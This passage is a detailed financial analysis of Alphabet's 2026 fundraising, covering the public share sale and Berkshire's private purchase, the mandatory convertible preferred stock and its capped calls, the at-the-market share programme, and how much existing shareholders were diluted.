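The day after pricing, PYMNTS reported that Reuters had attributed the larger offering to investors' interest in technology companies that were expanding their AI infrastructure, but PYMNTS named no buyer of the public shares. Berkshire, the one investor Alphabet identified, bought its $10 billion privately. Anthony Gutman, co-chief executive of Goldman Sachs International, told CNBC that the offering was "very manageable" relative to the size of the stock market, as Parameter reported. Goldman had led the sale and had an interest in describing it as a success, but the trading figures support Gutman's remark. Alphabet sold 29.3 million Class A shares, about one day's average trading in that class,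 which Parameter puts at 28.9 million shares.

The buyers were probably mutual funds, pension funds, sovereign wealth funds and hedge funds. Banks normally sell most of such an offering to large institutions rather than individual investors. Many of these institutions probably already owned Alphabet shares, since it is one of the largest companies in the main American share indices.

Readers can look for possible buyers by comparing the Form 13F reports for June 30, which were due in mid-August, with those for March 31, but the reports do not give the date, price or source of a purchase. A fund that bought a million shares in the offering on June 2 would report the same increase as one that bought a million on the exchange in April.

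The offering was also too small to stand out in these reports, at less than 0.5% of Alphabet's shares. At the average daily volume that Parameter gives, investors would have traded about 1.8 billion Class A shares during the quarter, about 60 times the number in the offering. A large index fund manager may report an increase of several million shares simply because its clients put in more money.

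Some buyers would not appear in the filings at all. Individual investors, smaller managers and some foreign institutions do not file the form, and a hedge fund that bought at the discount and sold a few days later would have had no shares left to report as of June 30. A fund that bought shares in the offering but sold more of its older ones would show a decrease.

Berkshire added 19 or 20 million shares beyond its private purchase. Press reports say it bought them on the market, but its 13F would look the same if some had come from the public offering. Only the allocation list would show who bought what in the offering, and the banks don't have to publish it.

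## The preferred stock that converts in 2029

Alphabet's mandatory convertible preferred stock raised $19.25 billion, almost as much as its public sale of ordinary shares. The preferred stock converts into ordinary shares in May 2029, whatever those shares are then worth. Buyers can't choose to get their money back instead, as holders of a normal convertible bond usually can.

### Two series, sold in $50 units

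Alphabet issued 19.25 million preferred shares, each with a face value of $1,000. It deposited them with Computershare, a company that keeps shareholder records, which divided each one into 20 depositary shares. The public bought the 385 million depositary shares at $50 each. Each depositary share carries one-twentieth of a preferred share's dividends, votes and conversion rights.

Half of the issue, Series A, converts into Class A shares and trades on Nasdaq as GOOGM. The other half, Series B, converts into Class C shares and trades as GOOGN. Both series have the same dividends and dates. Neither could close without the other, which guaranteed Alphabet would keep its even split between voting and non-voting stock.

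If Alphabet went into liquidation, it would first have to pay everyone who had lent money to it or its subsidiaries. Preferred holders would come next, ahead of ordinary shareholders, with a claim to $1,000 per preferred share plus any unpaid dividends.

This protection matters only if Alphabet fails before May 2029, which is very unlikely for a company with more cash and securities than debt. It does not help holders if the share price falls, because Alphabet does not normally have to repay the $1,000. Alphabet warned buyers in the prospectus that they bear "the entire risk of a decline" in the price of its Class A shares.

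Preferred holders have almost no voting rights. They can elect two extra directors if Alphabet misses six quarterly dividends. Alphabet needs the consent of two-thirds of them to create a class of stock that ranks above theirs, or to change the preferred stock's terms in a way that seriously harms them.

### The dividend

The 6.25% dividend comes to $62.50 a year on each $1,000 preferred share, or $3.125 on each depositary share. Alphabet's ordinary shares paid $0.88 a year at the latest rate, about 0.25% of their public offering price.

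The preferred stock has 12 dividend payment dates, in the middle of every February, May, August and November from August 2026 to May 2029. The first dividend covered only about ten weeks and came to $12.15 per preferred share. Each of the other eleven should be $15.625. A buyer who holds from issue to conversion therefore collects about $184 on every $1,000.

Dividends on the whole issue cost Alphabet $1.2 billion a year and about $3.5 billion in total. Alphabet can easily afford the annual cost with $174 billion of operating cash flow, but it is large for the amount of stock involved. The preferred stock was worth less than 0.5% of Alphabet's market value when issued, yet it added about 11% to the company's dividend payments.

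Alphabet can pay the dividends in cash, shares or both. If it pays in shares, it must value them at 3% less than their recent average price, so holders get slightly more than the stated dividend. At a share price of $355, paying a full year's dividends this way would take about 3.5 million shares and cost Alphabet an extra $37 million. The number of shares is also limited, but the limit would matter only if the Class A price fell below about $128. Alphabet chose cash for the first payment, according to its second-quarter report.

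The board may also decline to declare a dividend, though a healthy company would have little to gain from doing so. Unlike a missed interest payment, a skipped dividend would not put Alphabet in default, but the unpaid amount would accumulate. Until Alphabet paid what it owed, it could not pay dividends on its ordinary shares or buy them back, with limited exceptions. If it still owed dividends at conversion, it would generally have to make them up with additional shares.

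### How many shares holders will receive

The number of shares depends on the average market price over 20 trading days shortly before May 15, 2029. On the normal exchange calendar, those days run from April 16 to May 11. Each day's price is an average of that day's trades, weighted by size. Averaging makes it harder for a single bad day, or a trader with an interest in the result, to change the outcome.

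For Series A, the conversion rule has three ranges:

| Average Class A price | Class A shares for each $1,000 of preferred stock | Value at the average price |
|---|---|---|
| Below $355.11 | 2.8160 | Less than $1,000 |
| $355.11 to $444.05 | $1,000 divided by the average price | $1,000 |
| Above $444.05 | 2.2520 | More than $1,000 |

The lower boundary, which the prospectus calls the initial price, is $1,000 divided by 2.8160, which is 8 cents below the public offering price of Alphabet's Class A shares. The upper boundary, the threshold appreciation price, is $1,000 divided by 2.2520, or 25% above the lower one.

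If the share price falls, preferred holders get about as many shares as they could have bought with the same money in June 2026, so they bear the whole loss. If it rises by up to 25%, they get fewer shares the more it rises, always worth $1,000, so they gain nothing. Above $444.05 the number of shares stops falling, and holders benefit from any further increase, but with only 80% as many shares as a direct buyer would have.

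Series B works the same way. Holders receive 2.8420 Class C shares if the average Class C price is below about $351.86, and 2.2740 if it is above about $439.75.

The average can differ from the price on the day holders receive their shares. Suppose Class A shares average $400 over the 20 days but have dropped to $380 by May 15. A holder gets 2.5 shares, worth $1,000 at the average price but $950 at that day's price.

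Alphabet must adjust the conversion rates for share splits, spin-offs and certain other distributions to ordinary shareholders. It does not have to adjust them when it sells new shares for cash or issues shares to employees. The $40 billion programme of gradual share sales can therefore dilute preferred holders in much the same way as ordinary shareholders.

### What $1,000 of preferred stock could be worth

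The table compares $1,000 of Series A with $1,000 of Class A shares, or 2.8153 shares, bought in the public offering. It assumes that the ordinary dividend stays at $0.22 a quarter for eleven payments, that nobody reinvests dividends, and that the average price equals the price on the conversion date.

| Class A price in May 2029 | Preferred, without dividends | Preferred, with dividends | Ordinary shares, without dividends | Ordinary shares, with dividends |
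|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $704 | $888 | $704 | $711 |
| $300 | $845 | $1,029 | $845 | $851 |
| $400 | $1,000 | $1,184 | $1,126 | $1,133 |
| $444 | $1,000 | $1,184 | $1,250 | $1,257 |
| $533 | $1,200 | $1,384 | $1,501 | $1,507 |
| $600 | $1,351 | $1,535 | $1,689 | $1,696 |

If Class A shares finish below $355, the preferred holder ends up about $177 ahead, because both investors have almost the same number of shares but the preferred holder has collected far more in dividends. Those dividends also mean that the preferred holder loses money only if Class A shares finish below about $290, 18% less than the public paid in June.

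The advantage disappears at a share price of about $418. Above that, the ordinary shares do better, by $161 at $600 and almost $390 at $1,000.

The preferred stock therefore suits an investor who expects Alphabet's shares to rise slowly, stay flat or fall moderately. An investor who expects a large rise would do better with the shares themselves. One who fears a collapse would probably do better owning neither, since $184 of dividends would be small compensation for losing half or more of the $1,000.

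### Early conversion and takeovers

A holder of 20 depositary shares, which together represent one $1,000 preferred share, can convert them at any time before May 15, 2029, but only at the minimum rate of 2.2520 Class A shares. Holders rarely have a good reason to do this. At a share price of $355, they would receive only about $800 of stock. Even at $600, when the minimum rate would apply anyway, they would give up the remaining dividends and the right to extra shares if the price fell back. Early conversion might make sense for someone who urgently needed Class A shares, for example to return borrowed stock.

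Alphabet cannot force holders to sell the stock back to it early, though it can buy depositary shares in the market like anyone else.

If another company takes over Alphabet, or in certain similar events, holders have at least 20 days to convert at a rate that depends on the date and the takeover price. They also receive the present value of their remaining dividends, discounted at 4.09% a year. Just after the issue, that would have been roughly $173 per $1,000.

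Alphabet's quarterly report describes conversion in a takeover as automatic, but the more detailed prospectus lets each holder choose whether to convert. The difference is unlikely to matter, because nobody can take over Alphabet without the consent of Page and Brin, who together held 52.7% of the votes in April.

### The capped calls

Alphabet used part of the proceeds to buy capped calls on its own shares. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, so it gains value when the share price rises above the strike. A capped call's payoff stops growing once the share price reaches a second, higher level, which made the options cheaper.

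The options cover the minimum number of shares Alphabet must issue on conversion. Their strike prices equal the upper boundaries in the conversion rule, $444.05 for Class A and about $439.75 for Class C. Their caps are $532.67 for Class A and $527.80 for Class C, about 50% above the public offering prices.

Alphabet put the cost of the options for the basic Series A offering at $439.7 million, or $52.50 per preferred share. At the same rate, the options for both series, including the extra stock the underwriters bought, would cost $1.011 billion. This is consistent with the $1.0 billion in the quarterly report and is about 5% of what buyers paid for the preferred stock.

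When the options expire, Alphabet can take its gain in its own shares or in cash. It owes the banks nothing more in either case. These are the results for one $1,000 Series A share if Alphabet takes shares:

| Class A price in May 2029 | Shares Alphabet gives the holder | Shares Alphabet gets from the banks | Net shares issued | Value of net shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400, below the strike | 2.5000 | None | 2.5000 | $1,000 |
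| $500, between the strike and the cap | 2.2520 | 0.2520 | 2.0000 | $1,000 |
| $600, above the cap | 2.2520 | 0.3326 | 1.9194 | $1,152 |

At $400 the options expire worthless, and Alphabet has lost its $52.50.

If the share price is $500, each option is worth $55.95, the difference between $500 and $444.05. Alphabet has 2.2520 options for each preferred share, so the banks owe it $126 per preferred share, or 0.2520 shares at the market price. The preferred holder receives shares worth $1,126, so Alphabet gives up $1,000 of stock after subtracting what the banks deliver.

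At a share price of $600, the banks pay only the difference between the cap and the strike, which is $88.62 per option, or about $200 per preferred share. They would pay the same at $700 or $1,000. Alphabet's existing shareholders bear the cost of any rise beyond the cap.

With the options, the net value of the stock Alphabet hands over stays at $1,000 until the share price reaches $532.67, rather than starting to rise at $444.05. Alphabet recovers the cost of the options if Class A shares finish at about $467, or 32% above the public offering price. It can gain at most about $3.8 billion on both series together, before subtracting the $1.0 billion it paid.

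The capped calls are a separate contract between Alphabet and the banks, so they do not change what preferred holders receive. Alphabet paid $1.0 billion in cash for them and recorded the cost as a reduction in shareholders' equity. It will not revalue the options each quarter, so the cost will never reduce its reported profit.

#### How the banks protect themselves

Alphabet said only that the sellers of the options were one or more of the underwriters, their affiliates or other financial institutions. A bank that sells a call loses money when the share price rises, and it usually offsets this risk by buying some shares. It then adjusts its holding as the price changes and the expiry date approaches.

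Alphabet warned that the banks' initial trades could support its share price in June, and that the banks were likely to trade again during the 20 days that determine the 2029 conversion rate. Those later trades could raise or lower the average price, which would change how many shares preferred holders receive.

#### If a bank defaults

The banks have posted no collateral. If one became insolvent, Alphabet would be an unsecured creditor and might recover only part of what it was owed. It would still have to deliver all the shares due to preferred holders.

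Alphabet's exposure to the banks grows as its share price rises, because the options become more valuable, but the amount at risk is modest. Even if every bank involved failed when the options were worth the most, Alphabet would lose about $3.8 billion, or roughly eight days of its recent operating cash flow.

### Who buys this kind of stock

Hedge funds that use convertible arbitrage were probably among the main buyers. Alphabet told investors that it expected "many" holders and potential buyers to use this strategy. A fund buys the convertible security and sells the ordinary shares short, which means borrowing them, selling them and later buying them back to return to the lender. If the share price then falls, the fund's convertible stock loses value but its short position gains.

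Suppose a fund bought $1,000 of Series A in June and sold short two Class A shares at $355.20. If it kept both positions unchanged until conversion, the results would be as follows, before the cost of borrowing money and shares:

| Class A price in May 2029 | Profit or loss without the hedge | Profit with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | −$112 | $94 |
| $444 | $184 | $2 |
| $600 | $535 | $41 |

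The hedged figures allow about $5 for the dividends the fund must pay the owner of the borrowed shares. The fund gives up most of its possible gains but no longer depends on Alphabet's shares rising. In practice, a fund would adjust its short position many times over the three years, and much of its profit or loss would come from those adjustments.

If regulators restricted short selling, or if Alphabet's ordinary shares became hard to borrow, funds using this strategy would have less use for the depositary shares, whose price could then fall. Alphabet listed this among the risks.

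Other buyers hold such securities without a hedge. Some mutual funds specialise in convertibles. Funds that must produce income may want to own Alphabet but find a 0.25% dividend too low. American companies can often deduct from their taxable income part of the dividends they receive, which makes preferred stock attractive to corporate investors such as insurers. Individuals could buy too, since the units cost $50 and trade on an exchange. They may pay a lower tax rate on the dividends than on bond interest.

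Alphabet named no buyers of the preferred stock. Form 13F reports for June 30 are a better guide to who bought it than they are for the ordinary shares, because the depositary shares did not exist before June 5. Any fund that reported holding them must have bought them in the offering or in the first few weeks of trading. The reports do not include short positions, so they cannot show whether a fund was hedged or betting on Alphabet.

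Demand for the preferred stock seems to have been healthy but weaker than demand for the ordinary shares. Alphabet increased the basic preferred offering by 12%, compared with 20% for the ordinary shares, though it may have had other reasons for the difference, such as limiting its dividend costs.

### How the depositary shares have traded

Both series traded at around $50.70 on a Tuesday shortly after their first day of trading, according to Parameter. That was 1.4% more than buyers had paid. Class A shares were then at about $364, 2.5% above their own offering price. The depositary shares should normally move less than the ordinary shares, so the two increases are roughly consistent and don't suggest that Alphabet sold the preferred stock much too cheaply.

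The price appears to have fallen far since then. Upstox's *Alphabet Share Price* (2026), an Indian broker's quotation page, lists GOOGM at $39.62 on November 21, Indian time, near the bottom of a range of $39.51 to $52.99. A buyer at $50 would have lost about 18% by that date, even with two dividends.

This is a single price quote from a secondary source, which shows only 32,085 depositary shares traded that day. The quote is plausible only if Class A shares had fallen well below $355. With Class A shares at $355, the preferred stock should be worth roughly its issue price, because no serious doubt has emerged about Alphabet's ability to pay the dividends.

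### Why Alphabet might prefer this to debt or ordinary shares

Alphabet does not have to repay the preferred stock, just as it does not have to repay ordinary shares. If its data centres earn less than it hopes and the share price falls, Alphabet will give holders a fixed number of shares worth less in 2029, whereas it would still have to repay bondholders in full. It can also stop paying the dividend in an emergency, or pay it in shares.

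When credit rating agencies measure a company's debt, they generally count mandatory convertible preferred stock mostly or entirely as equity if it will convert within a few years, though their rules differ. Borrowing the same $19.25 billion would have increased Alphabet's debt by almost a quarter from its level at the end of March.

If Alphabet's share price rises, the preferred stock lets it issue fewer shares than if it had sold ordinary shares in June. Above $444.05, it issues 20% fewer. At the cap, after counting the shares it gets from the banks, it issues a third fewer.

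The preferred stock also brought in investors who would not have bought ordinary shares. To raise the entire $40 billion from ordinary shares, Alphabet would have had to roughly double that offering and probably accept a larger discount. Hedging reduces this benefit, because hedge funds sell ordinary shares when they buy the preferred. If funds bought half of the issue and hedged it as in the example above, they would have sold about $6.8 billion of ordinary shares.

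#### The case that it was expensive

Alphabet will pay about $3.5 billion in dividends on the preferred stock, which will be outstanding for just under three years, and has spent $1.0 billion on options. Together these come to almost 24% of the $19.25 billion it raised from the stock.

The 6.25% dividend also looks high compared with the interest Alphabet would pay on a bond. At 4.09%, the discount rate in the prospectus, borrowing $19.25 billion would cost about $790 million a year. Interest is normally tax-deductible and preferred dividends are not, so the after-tax cost would be about $620 million, roughly half the $1.2 billion annual dividend.

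This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the dividend is only partly a payment for the use of money. It also compensates buyers for taking the full risk of a fall in the share price while giving up much of any rise. The aircraft maker Boeing sold similar preferred stock in October 2024, when it was losing billions of dollars and close to losing its investment-grade credit rating. If the dividend mainly reflected credit risk, Boeing would have paid far more than Alphabet. It paid 6%, slightly less than Alphabet, partly because its buyers gave up only the first 20% of any rise in the share price, compared with 25% for Alphabet's buyers.

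A better test is what each method would eventually cost Alphabet's existing shareholders, which the next table shows for every $1,000 raised. The cost of borrowing is the $1,000 repayment plus after-tax interest at 4.09%. The cost of ordinary shares is their value in May 2029 plus the dividends paid on them. The cost of the preferred stock is the value of the net shares issued, plus dividends and the price of the options. The figures leave out bank fees and the timing of payments.

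| Class A price in May 2029 | Borrowing | Ordinary shares | Preferred stock with capped calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $1,095 | $711 | $941 |
| $400 | $1,095 | $1,133 | $1,237 |
| $533 | $1,095 | $1,507 | $1,237 |
| $600 | $1,095 | $1,696 | $1,388 |

The preferred stock is never the cheapest of the three options. Ordinary shares would have been cheapest if Class A shares finish below about $305, and borrowing would have been cheapest if they finish above about $437. The preferred stock ranks second in both cases. Between those two prices, it is the most expensive.

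That does not make the preferred stock a mistake, since Alphabet could not know in June 2026 where its shares would be in 2029. It costs less than debt if the AI investment disappoints badly, and less than ordinary shares if the investment succeeds. A company that is unsure about its future share price and does not want to add to its debt could reasonably pay for that protection.

The preferred stock is harder to defend as a sign of management's confidence, even though buying the capped calls may look like a bet that Alphabet's shares would do well. The calls return their full cost only if the shares rise by about a third, and if management had been sure of such a rise, borrowing would have been much cheaper for existing shareholders. At a share price of $533, debt would have saved them about $140 for every $1,000 raised, or $2.7 billion on the whole issue.

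The preferred stock is worst for Alphabet's existing shareholders, compared with a sale of ordinary shares, if the share price at conversion is below its June 2026 level. Alphabet would then issue almost exactly as many shares as in an ordinary share sale and get nothing back from the options. Existing shareholders would be about $4.4 billion worse off than if Alphabet had sold ordinary shares at the public offering price.

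## The $40 billion programme of gradual share sales

Alphabet's at-the-market (ATM) programme lets it sell new shares gradually on the stock exchange, mainly to cover the tax due when employees receive shares.

### How the shares reach the market

When Alphabet wants to sell shares, it tells one of the programme's three banks how many to sell that day and the lowest price it will accept. The bank then sells them in small batches at market prices, stopping if the price falls below that minimum. Either Alphabet or the bank can suspend sales.

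The company decides how quickly to sell the shares. Tesla used a programme of this kind to sell $5 billion of stock within a week in September 2020.

Selling this way should cost less than a public offering. In the June offering, Alphabet received 2.8% less than the closing price on the day of pricing, after the discount and the banks' fee. Under the ATM programme, it gives up only the banks' commission, at most 0.5% of the market price. On $40 billion of sales, the difference would be about $900 million.

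The disadvantage is that the proceeds are uncertain. Alphabet knew on June 2 how much it would receive from the public offering, but the amount it receives from an ATM sale depends on the share price that day. Steady selling can also lower the price slightly, and Alphabet warned shareholders that even the expectation of more sales could do the same.

The agreement also lets the banks buy shares from Alphabet and resell them, and Alphabet's second-quarter report says the company can sell shares "for forward settlement". In a typical forward sale, a bank borrows existing shares and sells them immediately, and the company later delivers new shares to the bank at a price based on the share price at the time of that sale. This largely fixes the price before the company needs the cash. The new shares may not enter the company's share count until months after investors buy the borrowed ones.

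The programme makes it harder for Alphabet to resume buybacks. American rules against market manipulation generally stop a company from buying its own shares while it is selling new ones, and Alphabet said it might have to suspend repurchases during sales under the programme. It bought back no stock in the third quarter, according to Rijo.

### Why the buyers are anonymous

When a bank sells Alphabet's new shares on the exchange, its orders mix with everyone else's. A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller in each trade, and new shares are identical to old ones, so neither Alphabet nor the buyers can tell who bought the new shares. An index fund that added Alphabet shares in August, for example, may have bought some of the new ones without its manager knowing.

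Even the banks have no list of buyers for these trades, although they have one for the June public offering. A bank would know the buyer only if it sold a large block directly to an investor it had approached.

### The change in how Alphabet covers employees' tax

Alphabet pays many employees partly in restricted stock units (RSUs), which are promises to deliver shares when the units vest, usually in stages over several years. In the United States, the value of the shares on the vesting date counts as wages. The employer must withhold tax on it and promptly pay that tax to the government in cash.

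Suppose 100 units vest when the share price is $350. The shares are worth $35,000, and tax takes 40%, or $14,000.

Under its earlier practice, Alphabet gave the employee 60 shares, never issued the other 40, and paid the $14,000 from its own cash. In effect, it bought 40 shares from the employee at the market price.

Many other companies use "sell to cover". The employee becomes entitled to all 100 shares, a broker sells 40 of them on the market, and the proceeds pay the tax. The company spends none of its own money, but it issues 100 new shares instead of 60.

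Under the new practice, the employee still gets 60 shares and Alphabet still pays the tax in cash. Alphabet then sells about 40 new shares through the ATM programme to replace that cash.

| For 100 vested units | Earlier practice | Ordinary sell to cover | New practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the employee keeps | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Shares sold on the market to cover tax | None | 40, by the employee's broker | About 40, by Alphabet |
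| Net effect on Alphabet's cash | Down $14,000 | None | Almost none |
| New shares in existence | 60 | 100 | About 100 |

Alphabet (2026) said in its June 1 announcement that the programme would "mimic" sell to cover. The comparison is fair because the cash and the share count end up almost the same.

One difference is that Alphabet can wait to sell, whereas in ordinary sell to cover the broker normally sells at about the time of vesting. Alphabet therefore takes the risk of a price change. If the share price fell to $320 before it sold, it would need to sell almost 44 shares to raise $14,000, compared with 35 at $400.

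The ATM programme could also affect voting rights. Alphabet's employee awards turn into non-voting Class C shares, but the programme covers both Class A and Class C. If Alphabet sold equal numbers of each, half of the replacement shares would carry a vote.

Alphabet calls this an "administrative change", which is accurate for employees, who receive the same number of shares as before. But it also affects shareholders, because the earlier practice worked like a standing buyback and the new one cancels that effect.

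Alphabet's accounts show that awards covering 86 million shares vested in the first half of 2026. Alphabet issued 142 million shares in total in that period, including about 87 million to Berkshire and to buyers in the June public offering. That leaves about 55 million for employees, so Alphabet must have held back roughly 31 million, or 36% of those that vested. Replacing the cash it paid in tax on them would have meant selling about the same number of new shares.

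### The $30 billion estimate

Alphabet expected to use about $30 billion of the ATM proceeds for tax obligations from calendar year 2026. That is surprisingly high, because Alphabet recorded only $10.8 billion of tax withholding on share awards in the first half, already 82% more than a year earlier. Reaching $30 billion for the full year would require more than $19 billion in the second half.

If the second half resembled the first, Alphabet would hold back another 31 million shares. At $355 a share, the tax on them would be about $11 billion, bringing the year's total to about $22 billion. To reach $30 billion with the same number of shares, the price would have to average more than $600. Or, at $355, about 150 million shares would have to vest in six months, which is half of the unvested awards employees held at the end of June.

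The June announcement does not break down the $30 billion. Alphabet may have expected unusually large awards to vest late in the year, including awards to employees of companies it had recently bought, such as Wiz. It may also have allowed for a higher share price, since the price had risen by about half between the end of September 2025 and the start of June. Neither explanation seems large enough to account for the gap on its own.

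The $40 billion figure may simply be a generous estimate, since too small a programme might have forced Alphabet to set up another within months. An overestimate would do little harm, because Alphabet does not have to sell all the shares and can put any proceeds it does not need for tax towards "general corporate purposes".

Alphabet said the new practice would last "for a period of time" but gave no end date. If it uses $30 billion for 2026, the remaining $10 billion would cover less than half a year of tax at a rate of $22 billion a year. After that, Alphabet would need a new programme or have to go back to paying the tax from its other cash.

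### What Alphabet has sold so far

Alphabet could not start selling shares through the programme until the lock-up ended in late July, so it probably sold the $12.4 billion of new stock that Rijo reports for the third quarter in about ten weeks. If all of that stock was sold through the programme, about $27.6 billion of the $40 billion remains.

At the June public offering prices, $12.4 billion is about 35 million shares, and at an average of $320 it would be about 39 million. The commission would be at most about $62 million.

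Spread evenly over roughly 50 trading days, the sales would have come to about $250 million a day. Investors trade around $10 billion of Class A shares alone each day, based on the average volume that Parameter gives. Alphabet's sales would have been about 2.5% of that, so the banks could probably have handled them without moving the price much.

Alphabet's third-quarter sales of $12.4 billion were probably larger than the quarter's tax bill. Withholding averaged about $5.4 billion a quarter in the first half, and the sales were more than twice that amount. They still fit the stated purpose if Alphabet was also replacing cash it had paid earlier in the year. Alphabet's wording allows this, because the $30 billion refers to the whole of 2026.

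Alphabet would have to sell another $17.6 billion in the fourth quarter to reach $30 billion by the end of December. Companies usually pause such sales between the end of a quarter and the publication of results, when they know things that investors do not. If Alphabet waited until it reported on October 28, it would need to sell about $400 million each trading day for the rest of the year. That is feasible but much faster than the third-quarter pace.

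Companies generally report ATM sales by quarter rather than by day. Alphabet's fourth-quarter sales should appear in its annual report; it filed the previous one in early February. If Alphabet has used forward sales, investors could already have bought more shares than the reported cash reflects.

### Whether the money is for AI or for employees

Commentators disagreed about whether to count the programme as AI funding. Bloomberg described the whole $80 billion as helping to fund Alphabet's AI spending. The headline of Alphabet's announcement encouraged this reading by describing an $80 billion raise "to Expand AI Infrastructure and Compute".

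Hargreaves Lansdown, a British investment platform, linked the public offerings and Berkshire's purchase to AI infrastructure, and the "drip-fed" $40 billion to tax and general corporate purposes. This matches the uses Alphabet gave later in the same announcement, and Cleary Gottlieb gives the same account of the ATM programme.

Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* argued that "the real number relevant to investors is $50 billion". That total excludes the $30 billion of the ATM programme for employees' tax but includes the other $10 billion. Alphabet also collected $50 billion in June, but that sum included the over-allotment options and nothing from the programme.

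Morningstar can reasonably leave out the $30 billion because Alphabet had already promised the shares to its employees. An investor who counted each unvested unit as one future share would already have expected 100 new shares in the example above, rather than 60.

The $30 billion still matters to investors, because under the earlier practice Alphabet would have had to find the same amount from its operations, savings or new debt. Alphabet's legal wording also does not firmly reserve the money for tax, since the company only "intends" to use the proceeds "primarily" for that purpose.

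Nor does the tax bill explain why Alphabet began to need outside money for it. In the first half of 2025, it covered $5.9 billion of withholding without selling shares and still spent $28.3 billion on buybacks. The following figures compare that period with the first half of 2026:

| First half of the year | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $63.9 billion | $84.9 billion | $21.0 billion |
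| Tax withholding on share awards | $5.9 billion | $10.8 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $39.6 billion | $80.6 billion | $41.0 billion |
| Acquisitions and stakes in private companies | $2.7 billion | $55.7 billion | $53.1 billion |

Operating cash flow grew by more than four times as much as the tax bill. If nothing else had changed, Alphabet could easily have kept paying the tax from its own cash. It needed outside money because it was spending far more on data centres, acquisitions and stakes in other companies.

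Bloomberg's description therefore oversimplifies where the money goes, but it comes closer than Morningstar's to explaining why Alphabet wanted the money. The programme is best understood as general funding for a company whose spending has outgrown its cash flow.

Alphabet records both the tax payments and the proceeds of share sales as financing, so neither affects its free cash flow. Treating the tax as an ordinary cost of paying staff would reduce free cash flow in the first half of 2026 from $4.3 billion to about minus $6.6 billion. The ATM programme can replace that cash, but only by selling shares.

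## How much existing shareholders were diluted

If Alphabet sells the full $40 billion of shares under its gradual programme and the preferred stock converts in 2029, an existing shareholder's percentage of the company will fall by about 2%. Someone who owned 1% of Alphabet would then own about 0.98%. By the end of September 2026, it had fallen by about half that much. Shareholders lost much less in value, about 10 cents a share for all four sales at June prices, because the buyers paid close to the market price.

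### Two kinds of dilution

Ownership dilution is the fall in a holder's percentage of the company when it issues new shares:

Ownership dilution = new shares ÷ (old shares + new shares)

Suppose a company has 100 shares and an investor owns ten of them. If the company issues 25 more to other investors, the investor's stake falls by one-fifth (25 ÷ 125), from 10% to 8%.

Value dilution is the loss per existing share when a company sells new shares for less than they are worth:

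Value dilution per share = new shares × (value per share − net price received) ÷ (old shares + new shares)

If the company sells the 25 shares for $10 each, the investor has 8% of a $1,250 company instead of 10% of a $1,000 company. Both stakes are worth $100, so there is no value dilution. If it sells them for $9 each, the company is worth $1,225, or $9.80 a share, and the investor loses 20 cents on each share.

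### How many new shares there are

Alphabet had 12,116 million shares on March 31, 2026. Its prospectus for the public sale listed a total of 12,284 million after the basic offering, but the figures for the three share classes add up to only 12,166 million. The class figures are more reliable because they match the March total plus the 51 million shares in the basic offering.

| Sale | New shares | Ownership dilution from this sale alone |
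|---|---|---|
| Public sale of ordinary shares | 58.6 million | 0.48% |
| Berkshire's purchase | 28.6 million | 0.24% |
| Preferred stock, when it converts | 43.6–54.5 million | 0.36–0.45% |
| ATM programme, if Alphabet sells all $40 billion at $350 | 114.3 million | 0.93% |
| All four | 245–256 million | 2.0–2.1% |

Only the first two rows are settled. Together they total 87.1 million shares, or 0.71%. Alphabet will issue the most shares for the preferred stock if its share price is low in 2029. If the price is high, the capped calls could reduce the net number to about 36 million.

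The ATM row is the least certain because the programme's limit is in dollars, so the number of shares depends on the price. The third-quarter sales of $12.4 billion that Rijo reports probably came to 35 million to 39 million shares. The price has since fallen, and Class A shares closed at $283.82 on October 29, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). The next table assumes that all $12.4 billion came from the ATM programme and that the preferred stock converts into the maximum number of shares.

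| ATM sales | ATM shares | Dilution from all four sales |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion at $350 | 114 million | 2.1% |
| $40 billion at $300 | 133 million | 2.2% |
| $12.4 billion, then no more | 35–39 million | 1.4–1.5% |
| $12.4 billion, then the other $27.6 billion at $283.82 | 132–136 million | 2.2% |

A much lower share price therefore adds only a little to the total. Whether Alphabet uses the rest of the programme matters more.

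### What happens to a holder of 1,000 shares

A shareholder who owned 1,000 shares in March and neither buys nor sells any will still own 1,000 shares after all four sales, but they will be a smaller part of the company. The third column below shows how many shares would have made up that same percentage of the company in March. The last column shows the holder's part of a $100 billion profit, assuming the profit stays the same.

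| Stage | Total shares | Equivalent number of March shares | Part of a $100 billion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 31 | 12,116 million | 1,000 | $8,254 |
| After the public sale | 12,175 million | 995 | $8,214 |
| After Berkshire's purchase | 12,203 million | 993 | $8,195 |
| After $40 billion of ATM sales at $350 | 12,317 million | 984 | $8,119 |
| After the preferred stock converts at the maximum rate | 12,372 million | 979 | $8,083 |

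To keep the same percentage of the company, the holder would have to buy 21 more shares, which would cost about $7,400 at $350 each. The table leaves out shares that Alphabet issues to employees.

The $171 fall in the last column assumes that the new money earns nothing. If Alphabet's profit rose by 2.1%, to about $102.1 billion, the holder's part of that profit would return to its original amount.

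### Why the loss of value was so small

After the discount and the banks' fee, Alphabet received $351.74 for each Class A share it sold to the public, $10.11 less than the closing price on June 2. The gap for Class C was $10.01. Across the 58.6 million shares sold, and including about $5 million of other expenses, the shortfall was $594 million, or 4.9 cents per share when divided among 12.175 billion shares.

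For a holder of 1,000 shares, that is a loss of $49 on an investment worth about $360,000. If Alphabet had given the new shares away, the loss would have been about $1,730. Existing shareholders lost the 2.8% of the new shares' market value that Alphabet did not receive.

The other sales add about five or six cents a share:

- **Berkshire's purchase:** Berkshire paid $289 million less than the June 2 closing prices, which cost existing shareholders 2.4 cents a share.
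- **Preferred stock:** The banks' fee was $187 million, or about 1.5 cents a share. The preferred stock had no earlier market price from which to measure a discount.
- **ATM programme:** The banks' commission can be at most $200 million on $40 billion of sales, or about 1.6 cents a share.

The June 2 price already reflected the news of the sale. Relative to the June 1 close, the public sale and Berkshire's purchase together cost existing shareholders about 17 cents a share, still less than 0.05% of the price.

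All these figures assume that the market price reflected what the shares were worth. Morningstar estimated their fair value at $433. If that was right, Alphabet sold 87 million shares for about $83 less than they were worth, and existing shareholders lost about 60 cents a share. If the late-October price of about $284 was closer to their real value, the new buyers overpaid and existing shareholders gained about 50 cents a share. Either amount is several times the cost of the discount and fees, so the timing of the sale mattered more to existing shareholders than what the banks charged.

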